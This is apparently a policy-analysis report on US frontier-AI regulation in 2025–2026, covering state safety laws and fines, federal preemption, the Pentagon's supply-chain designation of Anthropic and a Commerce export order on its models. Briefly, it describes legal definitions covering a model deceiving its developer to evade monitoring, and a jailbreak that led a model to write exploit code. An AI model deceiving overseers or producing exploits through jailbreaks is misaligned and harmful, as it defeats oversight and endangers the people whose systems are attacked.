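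New York's legislature had approved fines of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down. The state opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the public may learn little from the incident reports because the state's public records law does not apply to them.

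The definition of a critical incident is narrow. In the Illinois version, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins of summer 2026 apparently injured nobody, so a law with this definition probably would not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report them unless their models had deceived the companies in this way.

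The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, because Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. This is a real danger because the market has only a handful of customers.

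California's law also depends heavily on what developers choose to promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. The group could not seek a fine itself, because only the state's attorney general can. A developer can avoid such disputes by promising less. Bullock notes that xAI complies with the law through a short framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, still considers compulsory disclosure the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

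### Fines as a share of revenue

The table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of the smallest developer that would be subject to all the main state duties, and with Anthropic's sales of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026.

| Fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $35 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State law, first violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| New York or Illinois, later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.009% |
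| EU: 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% or slightly more | 3% |

Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 15 minutes. The maximum European fine would equal about 11 days of its sales.

A state fine can still work when complying is cheap. Most large developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them, and Anthropic supported SB 53. An audit costs more than publishing a framework. If it cost $5 million a year and the state treated each missed audit as a single violation, a company that cared only about money would skip it and pay the $3 million fine. A company with a public reputation for safety would probably still do the audit, but regulators have less need to worry about that company.

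The European fine could justify much more expensive precautions. At Anthropic's size, a $100 million precaution would be worth taking if it removed a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, whereas none of the state laws lets officials stop a release because a model did badly in safety tests. Illinois bars large developers from operating there without a disclosure statement on file, but the penalty is only $1,000 a day.

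### Why moving the head office would not help

The EU Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there to deal with the Commission. If OpenAI moved from San Francisco to Texas or Dubai, its European duties would not change, and it would still be subject to SB 53 as long as it kept doing business in California.

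Unlike the encryption export rules of the 1990s, these laws give developers little reason to move their head offices or do their technical work elsewhere.

A developer can escape the European rules by not selling in Europe, and some have withheld particular products. Whether leaving makes sense depends mainly on how much the developer sells there. A company that earns 2% of its revenue in the EU would lose more from one maximum fine than from a year without European sales. One that earns 20% there would lose nearly seven times the maximum fine in a year by leaving. The largest developers sell to businesses worldwide, so they are more likely to comply or go to court than to leave.

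A law tied to sales works less well if a developer keeps its best model for its own engineers. California and Illinois partly address this by requiring large developers to send officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

### The federal campaign against state laws

President Trump wants to replace state AI rules with a lighter national policy. He could not cancel them himself, because a federal rule overrides a state law only if Congress has passed or authorised it, and Congress had passed nothing on frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which instead uses lawsuits and federal funding to oppose state AI laws.

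The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) gives as its main grounds that states are unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override their laws. Both grounds look weak against the frontier laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farmers were in other states. Also, no federal safety rule for frontier models existed that could override the state ones.

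The Justice Department's first case under the order was apparently in Colorado, according to the law firm Proskauer. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 over a state law against discrimination by AI systems, and the department joined the suit later that month. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an official who accused Colorado of forcing companies to build ideology into their products. Colorado then replaced the law with a milder one. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but legislators were trying to change the law before the department joined. Developers can learn little about SB 53 from the case, because SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks rather than discrimination.

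The order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that about $20 billion of that money was still on hold in June 2026, pending new guidance. California's $1.42 billion grant required the state not to enforce its internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). California accepted the money but disputed the conditions. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the rules the state wanted to keep concerned telephone service for remote customers and equal treatment of internet traffic, not AI.

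New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws despite the threat. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act less than two weeks after the order, and Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law seven months after it.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required disclosure, incident reports and audits by licensed auditors. In exchange it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry groups, campaigners and unions objected, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes.

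The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It determines which companies are covered by how much they spend on AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended, and would set a single national standard for disclosure, audits and reports on catastrophic risk (Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and welcomed its narrower override of state law.

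Senate negotiators were considering a stronger measure that would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should test the models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

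Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the session ends in January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### One national rule, or state laws until there is one?

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security (Biometric Update). Companies also object to following 50 sets of rules, which is a fair complaint about AI law in general but a weak one about frontier safety, where only three states have broad laws, with similar requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), describes these laws as essentially a national framework already. A developer that meets the 72-hour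 deadline will also meet California's 15-day one.

Bullock makes a better case for a federal law. The federal government has far more money and expertise than any state, and the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety frameworks and revoke a careless auditor's licence. Building this capacity would take years, which is a reason to start before a crisis.

Bullock nevertheless opposed the June draft because it would have removed too much state law. It covered any state law "specifically regulating" AI development, and courts would probably apply that phrase to laws that regulate AI development in effect, even if they nominally regulate something else. The draft could therefore have cancelled state rules on child safety and training data without replacing them. It would also have prevented states from responding to new dangers until about 2030. Pritzker says Congress has been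 unwilling to act because many of its members are captive to special interests (Capitol News Illinois).

Removing the state laws before federal duties are in place would be a mistake, because developers would already have what they want from a federal bill and would have less reason to support one. Even the expectation of a federal override weakens the state laws, since a developer that thinks Congress will cancel the Illinois audit requirement has little reason to prepare for it.

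Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if those are equally strict on incident reports, risk reduction and independent audits. This avoids duplication without leaving a gap in regulation. Congress could do something similar by ending each state duty only when an equivalent federal one takes effect.

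## Government contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2025–2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but a president can set terms for the models that federal agencies buy without one. In early 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to demand that Anthropic drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the lawsuits that followed were still pending in late November.

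### How purchase terms become rules

The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president set policies to make federal buying economical and efficient. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter used it to issue an order barring companies that exceeded his wage and price guidelines from large contracts. Unions sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order the next year in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the guidelines and economical buying, because contractors that held down wages and prices would probably charge the government less. Courts have used this close-nexus test ever since.

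Most federal agencies impose conditions on contractors through standard clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, their procurement rulebook. A company accepts the clauses in its contract by signing it, and many clauses require the company to put the same term in its subcontracts. If the company breaks a term, the agency can end the contract. It can also bar the company from new contracts across the government, usually for up to three years, after giving it notice and a chance to respond. A company that lies about compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's loss.

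In September 2021 President Biden used the Procurement Act to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against Covid-19, on the theory that healthy workers miss fewer days. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against the requirement. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that a president with this power could also order contractors' employees to lose weight. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but Biden withdrew the requirement in May 2023 before the Supreme Court could settle the question. Appeals courts later also split over a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers.

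After these cases, a contract term is most likely to survive in court when it concerns the work the government is paying for. An agency could easily require tests of a model it is buying. A requirement to test every model the developer trains, including those the government never buys, would look more like the vaccine rule. The First Amendment sets a similar limit on funding conditions. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups fighting AIDS with federal money adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the government was using its money to control what they said outside the programme.

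A purchase term is much more powerful if it also requires contractors to avoid a supplier. Congress had to pass a law to impose this requirement for Huawei in 2018. The law forbids agencies to sign contracts with companies that use Huawei equipment as an essential part of their systems, even for work unrelated to the government. Huawei sold little to federal agencies, so losing their business would hardly have hurt it, but the law gave every company that wanted a federal contract a reason to remove Huawei's equipment.

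### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce either limit in practice, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor stop that use.

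That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what was possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

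On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order made the subject of the Pentagon's disagreement with Anthropic a condition for all AI suppliers.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

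### What the Defense Production Act could demand

An ordinary rated order under the Defense Production Act would only have put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) looked instead at the Act's broader powers to make a company accept a contract and to allocate services. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, concluded that what the Act allowed depended on which of two things the Pentagon wanted.

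The Pentagon might have wanted the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, because the weights and abilities would not change. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its service and that it did not sell Claude to anyone without them. That would fit the exception for things a company does not supply, but the Commerce Department can override that exception. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power slightly favoured the government. The California record strengthens that view, because it shows that the Pentagon could have had an unrestricted Claude without Anthropic changing the model.

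The Pentagon might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Congress never clearly said that the Defense Production Act can force a company to create one. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. It would also have a stronger case than the FBI had against Apple in 2016, because the Act expressly allows some compulsion. But a court might still be reluctant to make a company build something so contrary to its own product, and nobody knows how far the First Amendment protects a developer's training decisions.

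Because disobeying an order is a crime, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to intervene within days. He also noted that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. But Anthropic refused the next day, and Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead.

### The boycott and the designations

On 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This ban was broader than the Huawei law, and no act of Congress backed it.

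OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract within hours. It agreed to all lawful uses, but said that existing law and its technical safeguards would rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that these safeguards were "safety theater". Days later OpenAI said it had added an explicit ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. If the Pentagon accepted that ban, it probably didn't punish Anthropic solely for its limit on surveillance.

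Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. He used two statutes, which are similar but lead to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A 2011 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Danger | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect | Keeps a supplier out of the Pentagon's national security systems | Keeps a supplier's products out of the department's systems, including contractors' work on them |
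| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Neither statute covers a boycott by every military contractor. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for one.

### The government's case: dependence on a supplier

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to a limit.

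Thayer (2026) made the same argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the Pentagon faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful military uses.

The government's sabotage argument was weak. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version and decide whether to install it.

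The concern about dependence makes more sense without the allegation of sabotage. A commander who has planned around Claude would not want to have to ask Anthropic for permission, or to find that the company will not renew the contract. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it does not justify stopping a company that makes uniforms from using Claude for its accounts.

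### Anthropic's case: retaliation

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Hegseth had bypassed the ordinary procurement rules, under which officials can stop work, end a contract or bar a supplier after a fair hearing. The company said he did this to punish it for its public statements, which the First Amendment forbids.

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, the boycott and the designation under the 2011 law. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

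The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June and that Anthropic challenged that decision too.

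Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Much of the evidence for retaliation came from the government itself. Michael's memo, written one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here". That spring, officials also discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, for sensitive work. Lin doubted that they would have pursued a contract or considered using Mythos if they really believed Anthropic might sabotage its products.

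The Pentagon also failed to follow required procedures. Its rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The 2011 law requires the department to explain to Congress what milder measures it considered, and nobody did so. Lin also found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before they acted.

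The Pentagon said on 3 September that the designation still stood. This was true of the designation under the 2018 law, which Lin had no power to review.

### The appeals court sides with the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In his majority opinion, Katsas read "manipulate" to mean control, so a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The decision depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

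Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the 2018 law to address deceptive sabotage, and warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon thinks unreasonable becomes a risk.

Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs in the law's definition, which supports the majority's reading. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage," and courts usually read a general word in light of the specific ones before it, which supports Henderson's reading. That reading also fits the law's purpose better, because nothing is hidden from the buyer when a contract term is negotiated openly.

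Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

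The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction. MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold in April to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Unless either appeals court changes this, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot enforce the boycott.

### A $200 million contract and a loss of billions

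The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's sales in the twelve months to September 2026. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been at least 20 times the contract's yearly value. Anthropic had a reason to overstate its losses, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

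The boycott explains much of the difference. Anthropic relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's marketplaces for sales, and all three companies sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also supply much of Anthropic's computing. If the companies had taken Hegseth's words literally, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

Lin blocked the boycott within a month, so nobody knows how they would have chosen. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to defence.

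The narrower designation seems to have done much less damage. It has been in force since March, and Anthropic's sales have still grown rapidly. But its indirect effects could grow. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advised contractors after the September ruling to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company with a few defence contracts may find it easier to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a project where it is barred.

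The threat should have worked on a developer that cared only about money. Removing two contract terms required no engineering, while even a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $200 million, as much as the whole contract was worth. Anthropic may have expected to win in court, and it largely did in California. It also told the Pentagon that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that giving in could have hurt its standing with the engineers it wants to hire.

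Rozenshtein notes that by the time of the February ultimatum, several other developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. The Pentagon's demand therefore removed limits across much of the industry, although it failed with Anthropic, which became its main target.

### Could purchasing power impose safety practices?

The Pentagon used procurement to remove limits a developer had set, but it already uses the same power to impose security practices. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. It also met the government's strictest cloud-security standards for unclassified work, and it lets officials test each model before installing it. Anthropic accepted these requirements for contracts that supply less than 1% of its revenue.

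Agencies could write contracts that require incident reporting, better protection for model weights and an outside audit. A developer would probably accept a $5 million audit to keep a contract worth $100 million a year, but it would not delay its main commercial model by six months, because the delay could cost far more than the contract brings in. It could also satisfy many terms by making a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave its public models unchanged.

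Terms that apply to contractors' suppliers would be much stronger. If Congress barred agencies from contracting with any company that uses a frontier model whose developer has not passed an outside audit, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and thousands of other contractors would have a reason to demand the audit. A developer could not avoid it by giving up government sales. The Huawei law shows that Congress can write such a rule. A president who imposed one without Congress would face the objections that defeated the vaccine mandate.

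The D.C. Circuit's ruling might also let the Pentagon designate a developer that refuses safety tests. Such a designation would be easier to defend than the one against Anthropic, because an untested model could contain a hidden flaw. But it would cover only government systems, and a defense secretary who wanted models with fewer restrictions would have little reason to use it.

A conflict of interest is hard to avoid when the regulator is also a customer. The Pentagon wants models that do what commanders ask, and a single memo from Hegseth changed the terms for every supplier. His successor could add safety terms just as quickly, and the next secretary could remove them. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that writes a safety limit into a military contract risks exclusion for trying to enforce it, and the easiest way to avoid that risk is to leave the limit out.

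## The export order on Anthropic's models and federal review before release, June–August 2026

The Pentagon could stop using Claude, but it had no legal power to stop everyone else from using it. The Commerce Department came much closer to doing that on 12 June 2026, when it used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers that evening. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers choose whether the government could review their models before release.

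### The executive order of 2 June

In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Such a model could help hospitals and banks repair their systems or help criminals break into them. This helped prompt the White House to write an order on testing, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). An early draft gave the government 90 days with each model. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he worried the policy would weaken America's technological lead. The version he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

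The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, put three agencies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had until 1 August to write a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The NSA's director would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

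1. ask officials whether a model it was developing was covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
3. choose those partners together with the government

The 30 days come before even a limited release, so the public could wait much longer. The tests cover only hacking, although a model might also help someone make a biological weapon.

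Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limited only what officials could create under that section, and another clause preserved all the powers agencies already had under other laws. The Commerce Department's use of export law ten days later was therefore consistent with the order's wording, though not with how most developers understood it.

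The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and the Treasury knew about threats to banks but not AI. The order also has no rule for reviews that take longer than 30 days. In principle the developer could then release the model, but it would have to guess how the government would react.

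### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic had let the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attack Fable's safeguards before the release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It made Fable point out several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about the jailbreak. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic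 refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, of the kind earlier used to restrict Nvidia's chips, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its older models on sale.

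Lutnick gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the evidence only verbally, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company promised to obey but objected that the same standard would halt nearly every new frontier model. The next day an American official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

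On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of trusted partners and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, to access Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

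Lutnick's letter lifting the controls set out what Anthropic had agreed to, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its commitments in more detail:

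- Officials would get early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
- Anthropic would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams for joint security research and give the government computing power for tests.
- It would work with officials and rival companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

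### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone at launch. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested the limit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

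On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No law had required OpenAI to wait for the administration's approval.

The government then began to influence who could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early partners. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said officials now made that choice. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

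The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, asked for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group sued four federal offices for them on 1 September. The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether a developer that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose institute had tested Fable before its release.

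### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the June letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 export statute allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The export regulations also let the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. To defend the order in court, the government would have had to show that:

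- the models are a kind of technology or software that the export rules cover
- a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export
- the danger justified a licence for every foreign national in the world

The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Model weights fit this definition best, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign researchers and hardly any customers. Rozenshtein thinks the government could also argue that some of a model's answers are technology, because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any dangerous answers.

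The Commerce Department had also said since 2009 that using software in the cloud is not an export, and its three opinions saying so were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, it added that having the chance to see a technology does not count as receiving it. Fable's users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the weights or the code.

The government's best reply is that foreigners could use their access to copy a model through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of copying Claude this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving foreigners access resembles giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that computers run. A company may show object code to a foreign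 national in the United States without a licence, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original program from it. The comparison is good, but a court might consider distillation a more serious threat because companies already do it on a large scale. Even then, a limit on suspiciously heavy use would deal with distillation better than a ban on every foreign user.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted technology. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked the power. This is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. The department's own behaviour in November is stronger evidence, because it restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres by requiring licences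 for the chips, which avoided having to call remote use an export.

The order's worldwide scope would have been the hardest part to defend. The rule on military intelligence applies to a list of countries, but the letter also covered Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's British engineers. The Commerce Department often sends is-informed letters, but none had been so broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text makes the government's position look weaker, though a narrower order against users linked to China or Russia might have survived.

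Sanctions law would not have been a much better basis. It covers some cloud services, but it bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### Why no court ruled

Anthropic never challenged the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted before any judge had ruled on that argument.

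Suing would probably not have brought Anthropic's models back any sooner. The export order lasted 18 days, and in March Anthropic had needed 17 days to win a temporary injunction against the Pentagon, which was fast. Anthropic would also have had fewer legal arguments than in the Pentagon case, because the export statute shields the department's decisions from the usual challenges to federal agencies. And it would have needed the same department's goodwill for its next model.

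The coming share sale was another reason not to sue. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the sale, as could the risk that officials might switch off a model at any time. Lost revenue was probably a smaller worry than the effect on investors, because the models had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use older versions of Claude.

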